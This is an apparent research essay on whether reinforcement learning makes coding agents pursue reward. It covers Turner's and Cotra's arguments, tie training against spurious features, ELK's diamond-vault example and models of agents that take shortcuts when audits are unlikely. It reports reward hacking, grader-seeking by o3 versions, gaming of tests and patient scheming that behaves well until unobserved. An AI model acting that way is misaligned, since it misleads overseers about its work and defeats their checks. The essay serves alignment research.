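Some researchers doubt that agents are likely to aim at reward in the first place. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that policy-gradient training will not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

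His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active in the robot's network at the time, which are the ones that recognised the rubbish and moved it. If the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it still has no particular reason to press it, because its training hasn't strengthened any computations about pressing buttons. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would strengthen button-pressing and weaken its current goal of tidying.

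Turner also disputes the inference that an agent selected for high reward must want reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but it did not produce animals that aim to spread them as widely as possible. Turner accepts that some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behaviour with the highest reward. But under their conditions, a person would have to cross the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough, and he argues that no realistic agent explores its options that thoroughly.

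Most of this is compatible with the five-step argument, which does not depend on training making agents want reward. Its conclusion is only that decorrelated episodes put no pressure on an agent that already wants reward and knows how to get it. Turner's red-object example gives the designers some support. If correct audits make working code a condition of every reward, training selects for the pursuit of working code as strongly as for the pursuit of reward. Training no longer selects for both equally when the tests and the engineer are both wrong.

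Turner's robot also starts with no idea of reward. A language model trains on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about them that reinforcement learning can strengthen. In 2022 Turner said he had not yet analysed that case. He has since accepted that it weakens his argument. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did then, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

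A policy-gradient algorithm can also produce an agent that responds to reward without further training. Suppose an agent must repeatedly choose between two levers, only one of which pays out, and the paying lever sometimes changes. A network with no memory may learn to pull the left lever, and will keep pulling it after the change until training corrects it. A network that receives a record of its recent payouts can learn to switch after several failures, with no change to its parameters. The second network has learned to track reward, even though the algorithm only strengthened actions. This doesn't settle whether it wants reward, because the payouts are also its only evidence about which lever works.

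Turner disagrees that the many reports of reward hacking in 2025 prove him wrong. In a forum comment under the name TurnTrout, he concedes that a model in such a study optimises for something, such as passing the tests, but denies that this is what he meant by optimising for reward. A lookup patch is a way to pass the tests, but a pure reward optimiser would just as readily change the recorded score and leave the tests failing.

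Part of this disagreement comes from using two definitions of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues define it broadly enough that a model need not prefer a high number to a finished task, and the table requires only this broader kind. An agent that tries to satisfy whichever check determines its score will earn everything in the R-seeker's column, even if it would never tamper with the recorded score. So Turner could be right about the reward hacking seen in 2025 without undermining the argument about training targets.

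### Equal reward does not mean equal likelihood

Two motivations can earn the same reward without being equally likely to emerge. In the calculation above, when r_R and r_O are equal, the slope is zero at every value of p, so an agent that began as an outcome-seeker 95% of the time would be under no pressure to change. The result would depend on where the agent started and on which ways of thinking the training algorithm strengthens more easily. Mallen calls these influences "implicit priors", and they could favour either aim.

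One reason to expect reward-seeking is that it applies to every task. *Reward is not the optimization target* itself mentions that in varied training, thoughts about reward might help with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, whereas skill at mazes helps only with mazes. The general habit would then receive more reinforcement than any specialised one. Redwood Research suggests that training may favour fitness-seekers over schemers for a similar reason. A schemer needs extra reasoning to connect its long-term goal to the current task, and that reasoning may weaken if training never uses it.

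But "do what the designers want" applies just as widely as "get a high reward", and an agent with either aim must still learn specifics such as the leap-year rule. Turner suggests that training extends existing patterns of thought more easily than it creates new ones. For example, a person who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. Similarly, a language model that already tends to help users might extend that tendency to new tasks before it starts pursuing a high score.

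Cotra puts the burden of proof on those who expect training not to find the strategy that earns the most reward. In her *Appendices* she describes the kind of experiment that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model can recognise the colour red, then reward it for approaching red objects. They would predict that it would approach purple objects instead, because of some known bias in the training algorithm, and then show that it did. She would want to see many such predictions succeed, across different domains, before relying on such a bias to prevent reward-seeking.

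That demand is reasonable if the graders make mistakes that an agent can exploit. An outcome-seeker then earns less reward than it could, so the designers are relying on training to fall short of the maximum. The demand is harder to justify where the graders are right, because the outcome-seeker already earns the maximum reward there and the designers don't have to assume that training missed a better strategy.

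Decorrelated episodes may themselves affect these biases. Cotra worries that varied training with many tricky episodes would make simple habits unreliable, so an agent might do better by working out how to maximise reward in each new episode. But if the audits are right, the same episodes would also favour an agent that works out what the designers want done. The argument about targets does not settle which of these the agent will learn to do. It implies only that if the agent becomes an outcome-seeker, the reason cannot be that pursuing O earns more reward than accurately pursuing R.

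### Agents that aim at one grader

The argument is weakest for agents that aim at one particular check. A coding agent may have learned to make visible tests pass, regardless of who decides its reward. Turner interprets much of the observed hacking this way, and the V-seeker in the table is this kind of agent. Decorrelation works on it much as it does on a classifier. The tests predict the reward in ordinary episodes, but the designers can deliberately make them wrong, and the engineer's decision does not depend on them.

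Suppose an agent, before any decorrelated episodes, aims at the tests in 30% of its attempts, at the outcome in 60% and at the reward in 10%. Training then eliminates aiming at the tests, and the other two aims grow in proportion to their original shares, to about 86% for the outcome and 14% for the reward. Working code has become much more common, and most of the improvement reflects a real change in what the agent aims at. But the agent still makes six attempts at the outcome for every attempt at the reward.

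The designers could repeat the process with an agent that aims to please the first engineer, by adding episodes in which a better engineer overrules her. This method can rule out agents that aim to satisfy any particular check except the best one the designers have. It can't rule out an agent that aims to satisfy whichever check is final, because each time the designers add a check to override the others, that agent would aim to satisfy the new one.

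It therefore matters whether real agents have fixed targets of this kind. Højmark and colleagues report that some of their partly trained versions of o3 often searched for and read the grader, in up to a third of attempts on some sets of tasks. In one transcript, which they picked as an illustration, a model added unrelated text-processing to its code because a hidden grading file checked for it. An agent with only a fixed habit of passing visible tests would have had no reason to do that. But a learned habit of looking for grading files would produce the same behaviour, so the transcript does not prove that the model would follow whatever grader it was given.

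Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) says the misalignment of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen this trend, because tracking the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. If they are right, decorrelated episodes will help most early in training, while an agent's bad habits are still specific to particular graders.

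## The case for treating reward as one more feature

An agent choosing between two patches has to compare them, perhaps by whether each one works, how long it is, and how successful it will look to the grader. On this view, an agent that aims at the grader's verdict just gives a lot of weight to looking successful. If training can reduce the weight a model gives to length, it should be able to reduce this weight too. The difference between a rival target and a misleading feature would then matter much less in practice.

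Moya and colleagues provide the mathematics for this view. They count apparent success as a spurious feature, along with length, politeness and agreement with the user. They assume that people judge answers correctly and ask whether training still puts weight on the wrong features.

### Scoring answers on many features

In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Companies use these choices in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

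Moya and colleagues represent each answer as a list of numbers, φ = [φ_c; φ_s]. The causal features φ_c determine how good the answer is. The spurious features φ_s correlate with people's choices in the training data but don't affect quality. The model has a weight for each feature, θ = [θ_c; θ_s], and gives an answer with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ).

Let Δφ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let θ̃ be the change in the weights since training began. The preference margin is

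m = β θ̃·Δφ,

where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. DPO minimises the average of −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). This loss falls as the margin in favour of the preferred answer grows.

The analysis rests on three main assumptions. People's preferences would stay the same if someone changed only the spurious features, so the judges are not fooled. The margins stay well below 1, which allows a simple approximation to the loss. And no feature is an exact combination of the others. Training then settles where

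Σθ̃ = (2/β) μ.

Here μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is the matrix of average products of its entries. The main theorem is that if preferred answers differ on average from rejected ones in some spurious feature (μ_s ≠ 0), or if spurious differences tend to occur with causal ones (Σ_cs ≠ 0), the spurious weights are "generically" nonzero, meaning they are nonzero except when the two effects cancel exactly.

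With one feature of each kind, the solution for the spurious weight is

θ̃_s = (2/β) (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

For example, let the causal feature be quality and the spurious one apparent success, with Σ_cc = Σ_ss = 1, Σ_cs = 0.5 and β = 1. If preferred answers score 0.1 higher on average on both features, each feature gets a weight of about 0.13. With the same lead in quality, apparent success gets no weight only if its average lead is exactly 0.05.

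Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall after deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks as the training set grows, and an error due to the change in circumstances, which more data of the same kind does not reduce. If only the spurious features change, the second error depends on the spurious weights multiplied by the shift in those features' averages. A weight on apparent success therefore does no harm as long as the relationship between apparent and actual success stays the same. It becomes harmful when that relationship changes, for instance when an agent becomes capable enough to look successful without doing the work.

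One important exception involves the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers often assume describes how people choose between answers. In this model, the probability of choosing an answer depends on the difference in quality through the same function σ. If people follow this rule exactly and respond only to causal features, the best fit to unlimited data recovers their rule, with no added spurious weight. In the example, their choices would produce the average lead of 0.05 at which the two effects cancel. Correct preferences can still lead a model to put weight on appearance when people choose in some other way, such as always picking the better answer however slight its advantage, and appearance does not rise in proportion to quality.

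Even in the favourable case, training may add spurious weight along the way. The first adjustment moves the weights in the direction of μ, so it increases the weight on any spurious feature on which preferred answers score higher. Moya and colleagues simulated annotators who followed the Bradley–Terry rule on causal features alone. The spurious weights overshot the predicted values, then drifted down, but were still too high after 15,000 steps. By then the margins had grown too large for the approximation to hold.

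### Tie training

The researchers' remedy, tie training, takes three steps:

1. Find two answers to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in spurious features.
2. Balance the labels, either by tossing a coin to pick the "preferred" answer or by including the pair once in each direction.
3. Mix these pairs with the ordinary ones and train as usual.

In the coding example, a tie could be two correct and equally useful repairs of the date function. Only one would pass the grader's tests, because a badly written test requires a particular variable name.

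If m is the model's margin for one answer over the other, the average loss on a balanced tie is

½[−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)].

The average loss is smallest at m = 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the model favours the patch that passes by a margin of 2, which raises the loss to about 1.13. When the label agrees with the model, training pushes the margin up with a strength of 1 − σ(2), or about 0.12. When the label disagrees, training pushes it down with a strength of σ(2), or about 0.88. Both labels are equally common, so the stronger downward push shrinks the margin on average. Since the patches have the same causal features, training can shrink the margin only by reducing the weight on the features that differ.

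Ties can also increase the weight on quality. In the numerical example, suppose ties make up 30% of the training pairs and their differences in apparent success have a mean square of 5. The weight on apparent success falls from 0.13 to about 0.03, and the weight on quality rises from 0.13 to about 0.18, because quality now predicts most of what apparent success had predicted about people's choices.

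If α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ₀ and σ² are the mean squares of the spurious differences in ordinary pairs and in ties, Moya and colleagues prove in a simple symmetrical case that

(spurious weight with ties) / (spurious weight without) ≤ αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²).

The bound in the example is 0.32, and the actual ratio is 0.26. The proof needs a further condition to exclude sets of ties that would indirectly strengthen the pull towards spurious features.

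Decorrelated episodes are more direct than ties because they always push against apparent success, whereas a tie pushes in both directions and relies on the difference. But designers have to know which misleading feature to target, and the push continues after the weight on that feature reaches zero. With enough of these episodes, an agent might learn to avoid patches that pass the tests. The push from ties stops at zero, and it also works on features that nobody has identified, provided that some of the tied answers differ in them.

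### Neural networks and hotels

A real network has no ready-made list of features and weights, so Moya and colleagues tested whether the same effects appear without one. They scrambled causal and spurious features together before giving them to a small neural network. After training on ordinary pairs, the network's accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the spurious features agreed with true quality than when they disagreed. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, the gap fell to about 45 points and accuracy under reversal rose to about 70%.

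They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Features such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby did not, but in training they correlated almost perfectly with quality. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when the researchers kept that correlation, removed it or reversed it. Ties made up 30% of the data in the last two rows. In the "high-contrast" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the most attractive spurious features and the other had the least attractive. In the "low-contrast" ties, the spurious features followed whatever slight difference in quality remained.

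| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.20 | 81.85 | 76.90 |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |

The models with ties had more training data in total, but this does not explain the ten-point difference between the two kinds of tie under reversal. In a separate series of runs, making 10% of the data ties raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making 50% of the data ties.

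### Choosing the ties

Some ties do much more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculate how much a single tie would change a model's reliance on spurious features. If Δφ_s is the difference in spurious features between the two answers, the slope of the tie loss with respect to the spurious weights is

(β/2) tanh(m/2) Δφ_s.

The slope is zero when the margin m is 0, so a tie between two answers that the model already rates equally changes nothing. A larger margin produces a stronger push, up to a limit. A tie can increase overall reliance on spurious features because the other weights readjust. In the researchers' simulations, the calculation gave the correct direction of change for 99.8% of individual ties, including every tie that it predicted would increase this reliance.

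The full calculation takes a lot of compute for a language model, so they also tried choosing the ties with the largest margins. They selected 500 ties from a pool of 2,000 for a new version of the hotel task. Accuracy under reversal was 92.1% with the largest-margin ties and 74.6% with random ones, compared with 30.5% without ties. In another task, the model had to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and the misleading feature was the number of blue-diamond emojis in each. There, 500 selected ties gave 68.4% and random ones 59.3%. Ties also helped a larger model, Qwen3-4B, in both tasks, but the researchers trained it with only one random seed.

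One of the researchers' comparisons shows why it is risky to infer a model's aims from its behaviour. The results above come from models trained on ordinary pairs and ties together from the start. The researchers also took hotel models already trained on ordinary pairs and continued training them with ties. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy under reversal improved greatly, to 80.2%. But on new pairs of equally good hotels that differed only in spurious features, the average squared margin rose from 27.38 to 32.75. The models chose better hotels, yet they also separated equally good ones more strongly. A coding agent could similarly start choosing real fixes over lookup patches without putting any less weight on looking successful.

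### Who decides that two actions are equally good?

In the hotel experiments, the researchers could use a program to generate ties because they had written the formula for quality. They could change the lobby and leave the price alone. The experiments therefore met the second condition for removing a spurious feature, which is that designers can change it while holding fixed what matters. The emoji task also met this condition, since deleting a blue diamond does not make an answer less safe.

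Some ties are just as easy to build for coding tasks. The designers can write two descriptions of the same patch, one modest and one boastful. Because the code is identical, training on the pair should make the agent less inclined to boast. It is harder to build a tie around a flaw that a reviewer is likely to miss. If the designers also miss the flaw and label a broken fix as equal to a working one, training pushes the agent to treat working and broken code as equally good.

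The two answers don't have to be exactly equal. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, ties with small random differences in quality still reduced the spurious weights, as long as the spurious differences were much larger. But a judge's errors may not be random. Suppose a judge rates each answer as its quality plus b times its apparent success. When this judge declares a tie, the answer that looks better by an amount s must be worse in quality by b·s. Training makes the agent indifferent between the two when

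θ_s·s − θ_c·b·s = 0, or θ_s = b·θ_c.

The agent therefore learns to trade quality for appearance at the same rate as the judge. If a hurried judge has b = 0.5 and a careful one has b = 0.2, adding ties from the careful judge can lower the agent's rate towards 0.2, but no number of them will lower it to zero.

A reader raised this problem in an online discussion with the researchers. He imagined designers who label ordinary data by how good an answer looks on quick inspection, which has a correlation of 0.8 with its true quality. They cannot observe true quality, but a more careful inspection has a correlation of 0.95 with it, and the errors of the two inspections are closely correlated. The designers can therefore collect answers that score equally on careful inspection and hope that they are also nearly equal in true quality. The reader thought this might work but wanted a real test before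 drawing conclusions.

One of the researchers agreed with this description. He conceded that if designers have only the careful judge, tie training cannot improve on that judge, although it will still reduce the weight the model gives to what impresses the hasty judge. He also said that the method addresses cases in which a model learns the wrong lesson from correct data, and that it does not correct the data.

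This concession narrows the disagreement considerably. In the coding example, ties that the engineer has checked can weaken an agent's attachment to the tests, but not to whatever impresses the engineer. The argument about training targets leads to the same limit. Still, an agent that goes by the engineer's standards could be much better than one that goes by the tests, particularly in work where careful reviewers make few mistakes.

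### Moving from one bias to another

Reducing the weight on one spurious feature can increase the weight on another, an effect that may be called bias substitution. In the linear model, suppose people's preferred answers tend to be longer and contain more headings, but neither feature affects quality or correlates with it. Let each feature have a mean-square difference of 1 and an average lead of 0.1, and let the product of the two differences average 0.8, with β = 1. Ordinary training then gives each feature a weight of about 0.11.

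The designers worry about length, so they add ties that differ only in length. If ties make up 30% of the data and the mean square of their length differences is 5, the weight on length falls to about 0.02 and the weight on headings rises to about 0.19. Long answers usually have more headings, so the model can use headings to predict most of what it used to predict from length. On data like the original training set, the mean square of the two features' combined contribution to the margin falls by only about 10%.

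This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the combined contribution of the spurious features but not the weight on each one. If the ties differed as much in headings as in length, and the two varied independently, both weights would fall to about 0.05. Varied ties are therefore safer than ties aimed at a single known bias. The same applies to decorrelated episodes. If every false fix in them is a lookup table, an agent might find another way of gaming the tests that the designers did not think to include.

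### From prepared pairs to reinforcement learning

DPO learns from existing labelled pairs. The model's own choices do not determine which pairs are in the dataset, so the third condition for removing a spurious feature holds. A coding agent in reinforcement learning, however, learns only from patches it writes itself. The researchers have not yet proved similar results for reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, such as test results, which they list as future work.

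The method may not carry over directly. Suppose the coding agent usually writes a patch that passes the tests, and occasionally an equally good patch that fails. If the designers reward both equally, or toss a coin to decide which to reward, the average rewards are the same. Training then doesn't push the agent to change how often it writes each kind of patch, just as it doesn't push the agent to change a mixture of reward-seeking and outcome-seeking that earn the same reward. In DPO, the same coin toss weakens the preference for patches that pass, because a confident choice raises the loss more when the label contradicts it than it lowers the loss when the label agrees. Expected reward has no such asymmetry, so designers would have to add a penalty on the preference itself to the training objective.

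RLHF can use ties at an earlier stage, when the reward model is trained. The reward model learns from prepared pairs with the same kind of loss as DPO, and Moya and colleagues show that their analysis covers this training as a special case. Other methods also remove spurious cues from reward models. RRM trains them on neutral pairs with soft labels, which mark neither answer as the winner. Crome and CausalRM also try to solve this problem.

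However, a reward model is a separate system from the agent that trains on its scores. Suppose designers use ties to stop a reward model from giving extra points for confident descriptions of a patch. The agent should then boast less, and it will no longer lose reward for honest descriptions. But this fix, like a better audit, doesn't determine whether the agent pursues the intended outcome or the score.

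DPO has no separate grader to repair, so tie training changes the weights of the model that people will use. The analogy with spurious features is therefore strongest for a model that learns directly from prepared comparisons, and weaker for an agent that learns from a repaired grader's scores.

### Varying the grader

Designers could also change the grader from one episode to the next, as in evaluation-conditioned training. This resembles invariant risk minimization, with graders in place of environments. The hope, which Cotra discussed, is that the graders' different biases will cancel out.

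Suppose every grader gives 1 point for a real fix. Half of them add 0.3 for a long explanation and subtract 0.3 for a short one, and the other half do the opposite. If the agent cannot tell which kind of grader it faces, its expected score depends on the fix and not on the length of its explanation. The designers do not have to identify any grader's bias, but they need graders whose biases differ. If every grader adds 0.3 for a confident tone, varying the graders does not discourage that tone.

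An agent that can tell the graders apart will score 1.3 every time by writing long explanations for one kind and short ones for the other, while an agent that ignores the graders' preferences will average 1. Training now favours paying attention to the grader, which is the opposite of what the designers wanted. Invariance does not rule this out, because "do what the current grader rewards" is a single rule that works equally well with every grader.

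The agent does not need the grader's name to infer what will be rewarded, because the kind of task, the layout of the files or a phrase in the instructions might be enough. In one case, a stray description of a grader led an o3 model to choose an even number when a user had asked for an odd one. Designers can try to remove such clues, but they may miss one that is enough for the agent.

Ties have a related weakness. The linear model treats apparent success as a fixed property of an answer, but an agent may infer what will look successful from its beliefs about the grader. If it can recognise the tied pairs and has learned that a coin flip decides each one, it may have no preference within those pairs and still favour whatever scores well on the tests everywhere else. Its margin on every tie would then be zero, so the ties would not correct that preference.

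## How an agent can learn when its grader is fooled without caring about the outcome

The fourth condition for removing a spurious feature is that the learner gains nothing by telling edited examples from natural ones. An agent that treats tied pairs as a special case violates this condition. With photographs, careful editing largely meets it. It is harder to meet when the learner knows that people construct such examples and can work out which ones people are able to construct.

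### A diamond and two ways to answer

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether a dataset can separate "correct" from "looks correct to a human". Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera would show if the system carried out a possible plan. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for plans whose footage they would like. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and people might approve one that loses the diamond but leaves the camera showing a picture of it.

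To predict the footage, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The designers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases people cannot follow.

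Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator predicts what a person who saw the plan and the footage would believe, and answers with that. Both give the same answers whenever people are right, so training data from those cases cannot distinguish them. The human simulator scores better where people are wrong, because it reproduces their mistakes.

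*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* then considers a remedy much like decorrelated episodes. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and labels each case with what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer happens to check 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

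But another reporter can match the direct translator. It checks all hundred weaknesses, as an observer with endless patience would, and so finds number 9. It uses only ideas that people have, but it draws better conclusions from them than any real observer. The operator may occasionally do something that the predictor doesn't detect, but then both reporters are wrong. The two reporters give different answers only when a plan depends on something no person understands, such as an unknown fact about how transistors behave.

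| Kind of tampering | Truthful label in training? | Direct translator | Simulated observer | Best human-level reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious on camera | Yes | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it |
| Known only to the operator | Yes, from the operator | Reports it | Misses it | Reports it |
| Beyond human understanding | No | Reports it | Misses it | Misses it |

One response is to improve human understanding with AI assistants, so that the operator can stage and label harder cases. This moves the boundary between the last two rows but doesn't remove it. The researchers suspect that explaining knowledge to people may take far more computation than acquiring it. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Another response is for people to adopt whatever model of the world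 makes the best predictions, but that model might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond.

All of this is a worst-case analysis. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case, however unlikely, in which it fails. Their counterexample shows that truthful labels on staged deceptions do not guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show how often training would produce a dishonest one.

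### From answering questions to writing code

The reporter only answers questions, and every question in its training comes with a label that the researchers assume to be true. A coding agent chooses its actions, and an engineer checks only some of its work.

One limit still applies to both. Designers can build a decorrelated episode only around a fault they know about. When they plant a wrong answer in a test suite, they are in the position of the vault's operator. An agent that asks what a well-informed engineer could discover will write the real fix in every such episode, just as an agent that cares about the outcome would. Planting faults that are harder to discover would teach the agent to imagine a more capable engineer.

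The last row of the table matters little for a function that counts days, because people can check it thoroughly, but it matters more for a large program whose effects nobody can trace.

However, the coding agent has a simpler opportunity that the reporter lacks. Audits take a lot of time, so the engineer reads few patches and misses faults she could have found. An agent can act on this without superhuman knowledge if it has a fair idea of which episodes she will read.

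Christiano and colleagues compare the dishonest reporter to a possible agent that behaves well throughout training and seeks power once it is in use. Such an agent would match the honest alternative on every training example, so the designers would need something besides the training score to favour the honest one.

### Playing the training game

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* gives the fullest argument that an agent would behave this way. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks and rewards it largely according to human judgments. She assumes that such training is enough to produce extremely capable models, that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, and that it takes only basic, obvious precautions. She adopts the last two assumptions as a starting point for discussion, without claiming they are true.

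In Cotra's argument, Alex learns how its own training works because it reads about machine learning, helps to write training code and receives constant feedback from people. Its judges have blind spots, so in some episodes an action they would reject if they understood it earns more reward than the action they intended. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so it favours a policy of noticing those episodes and taking the action that earns more. Always being honest can at best earn as much as this policy, and only if the training data contain no situation in which Alex could realise that dishonesty would earn more. Cotra thinks that removing every such situation would take a particularly clever training scheme, extraordinary caution, or both.

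Staged temptations would not remove the incentive. In the *Appendices*, Cotra describes one in which Alex seems to have a chance to change its own scores. Alex loses a lot of reward if it takes the chance, and gains some if it declines or checks with a person. These episodes, which she compares to sting operations, give Alex a reason to judge how likely a given opportunity is to be a trap. As Alex learns things that no person knows, it will also find opportunities that nobody could have staged, which correspond to the last row of the table about the vault.

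The argument depends heavily on situational awareness, and in 2022 Cotra thought existing models had too little of it to play the training game. That assessment is now dated, because the partly trained versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied already searched for their graders and reasoned about them. It is less clear how far such models would go in estimating whether anyone will check.

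The argument is also weaker for tasks where the judges make no errors Alex could anticipate, because honesty then gets just as much reward. Cotra suspects the training game would still be more likely on these tasks, but she does not defend that claim in the essay.

### When the agent can predict an inspection

The effect of recognising an audit is easy to calculate. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 on average, because some honest attempts fail. A shortcut earns 1 if nobody detects it and −1 if an audit does. If a is the chance of an audit, and audits always detect shortcuts, a shortcut is worth

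(1 − a) · 1 + a · (−1) = 1 − 2a.

That is less than 0.6 whenever a is above 20%. If every episode has a 30% chance of an audit, a shortcut is worth 0.4, so honesty is the better choice.

Now suppose the agent can tell that two thirds of episodes have a 5% chance of an audit and one third have an 80% chance, which still averages 30%.

| Episodes | Chance of audit | Honest work | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
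| All alike | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lightly audited (two thirds) | 5% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Heavily audited (one third) | 80% | 0.6 | −0.6 |

An agent that takes shortcuts only in the lightly audited episodes earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.6 for an agent that is always honest. Training therefore favours agents that can tell lightly audited episodes from the others.

The engineer's audits may also mislead the designers about how often the agent takes shortcuts. This agent takes them in 67% of all episodes. But about 3% of all episodes are lightly audited ones that the engineer happens to read, while about 27% are heavily audited ones in which she finds honest work, so shortcuts turn up in only 11% of her audits. If she takes her audits as a fair sample, she will underestimate the agent's shortcut rate by a factor of about six.

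The agent doesn't have to be very good at judging which group an episode belongs to. Suppose it judges correctly with probability q for either group. When an episode looks lightly audited, the probability that it is lightly audited is 2q/(1 + q). A shortcut then earns more than honest work once q exceeds two thirds. In the cows and camels example, a classifier had to recognise the edited photographs about 98% of the time before a separate rule for them was worth having, because the honest rule already scored 93% and a misjudged photograph counted as much as any other error. The agent's threshold is lower because honest work leaves much more reward to be gained.

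Decorrelated episodes can create this kind of division. In the original proposal, the designers send every episode with a planted fault to the engineer and leave nearly all the others to the tests. A visibly wrong test answer then becomes a sign that the engineer will read the patch. She would also have to read a fair number of patches from ordinary-looking episodes to weaken that connection.

### A change of belief or a change of aim

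Decorrelated episodes could stop the shortcuts in two ways. The agent might come to expect more audits, or it might come to care more about whether the function works. Let b be the chance of an audit as the agent estimates it, and let w be the extra value it places on an honest attempt at the real fix, measured in units of reward. It takes the shortcut if

1 − 2b > 0.6 + w.

The agent takes the shortcut when b = 5% and w = 0. Either raising b to 30% or raising w to 0.4 stops it. After either change, the agent writes the real fix in every heavily audited episode, so an engineer who looks only at those episodes cannot tell which change has happened.

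If both agents later become almost certain that nobody will check, the one with the new belief goes back to shortcuts. The one with w = 0.4 has no reason to, since a shortcut is then worth at most as much to it as honest work. Experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader, like those of Højmark and colleagues, can help distinguish the two agents.

Training also treats the two changes differently. In the heavily audited episodes, both changes raise the agent's reward. In the lightly audited ones, an agent that comes to care enough about the function to give up shortcuts loses 0.3 of reward per episode, while an agent with accurate beliefs about each group loses nothing. Training therefore favors separate beliefs about the two groups if the agent can tell them apart. If it can't, the change of belief doesn't have this advantage.

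*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives a reason to care why an agent behaves well, not just whether it does. As a competent reward-seeker becomes more capable, it has an incentive to find creative new ways to obtain reward. Narrow habits are unlikely to lead to this. So an agent whose beliefs have improved while its aim has stayed the same could be more of a problem later than one with a crude habit of writing lookup patches.

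### Punishing the misconduct that designers notice

Designers often discover misconduct after they have rewarded it. Suppose the engineer later reviews old patches, finds some false fixes and changes the reward for those episodes to −1. If the original audit catches 5% of shortcuts and the review catches a fifth of the rest, the total chance of detecting a shortcut is 24%. The expected reward for a shortcut is then 0.52, so honest work earns a higher reward, which helps anyone who needs working software.

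Cotra expects such corrections to improve visible behaviour, but she worries about what the agent learns from them. It could learn never to take shortcuts, or it could learn that only the reward on record after all revisions counts, and so avoid only the actions that people might later discover and punish. She expects the second, and says that punishing failed or premature attempts to gain control would probably select for patient agents, which behave well until they expect misconduct to succeed. People would then lose the warning that an impatient agent would have given.

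Her argument is weaker for ordinary coding shortcuts than for attempts to seize power, which are her main concern. A shortcut in the date function earns at most one episode's reward, so an agent gains little by waiting for a better opportunity. Waiting is more worthwhile when a single success could bring a very large or lasting gain.

In an essay for Redwood Research, Mallen warns against training away visible reward-seekers. He calls a sincere offer of control over reward an "honest test", and expects it to make reward-seekers fairly easy to notice at first. Penalising agents that accept the offer may leave an agent that wants to keep its influence, a reward-seeker that no longer believes the offer, or a schemer that behaves well now for the sake of a long-term goal. All three pass the test by declining, as an outcome-seeker does, so passing is evidence against an open reward-seeker but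 does not help to distinguish an outcome-seeker from agents that have a reason to hide.

Mallen thinks developers with enough time could avoid this fairly easily by not fitting their training too closely to their tests. But if their methods kept producing misaligned agents, they would then keep finding misalignment. They would have to use an agent they knew was misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors. He worries that competition would push them to train harder against the warning signs.

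This is a risk, but it is not inevitable. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen points out that tests outside training also put pressure on misaligned agents, because what earns the most reward in training may look bad in the tests. A schemer that cannot reliably tell a staged opportunity from a real one may also give itself away. The agents that remain are not equally dangerous. Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers, the family that includes reward-seekers, safer in many ways than classic schemers, partly because separate copies of a reward-seeker generally do not share a goal. Developers would therefore be worse off if they removed a visible reward-seeker and got a schemer in its place.

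### Is it simpler to care about the outcome?

An agent that wants the function to work has to understand dates and code, while an agent that plays the training game also has to work out who will check the patch and what they will notice. If training favours simpler solutions, it might produce the first agent even where the second would score slightly higher.

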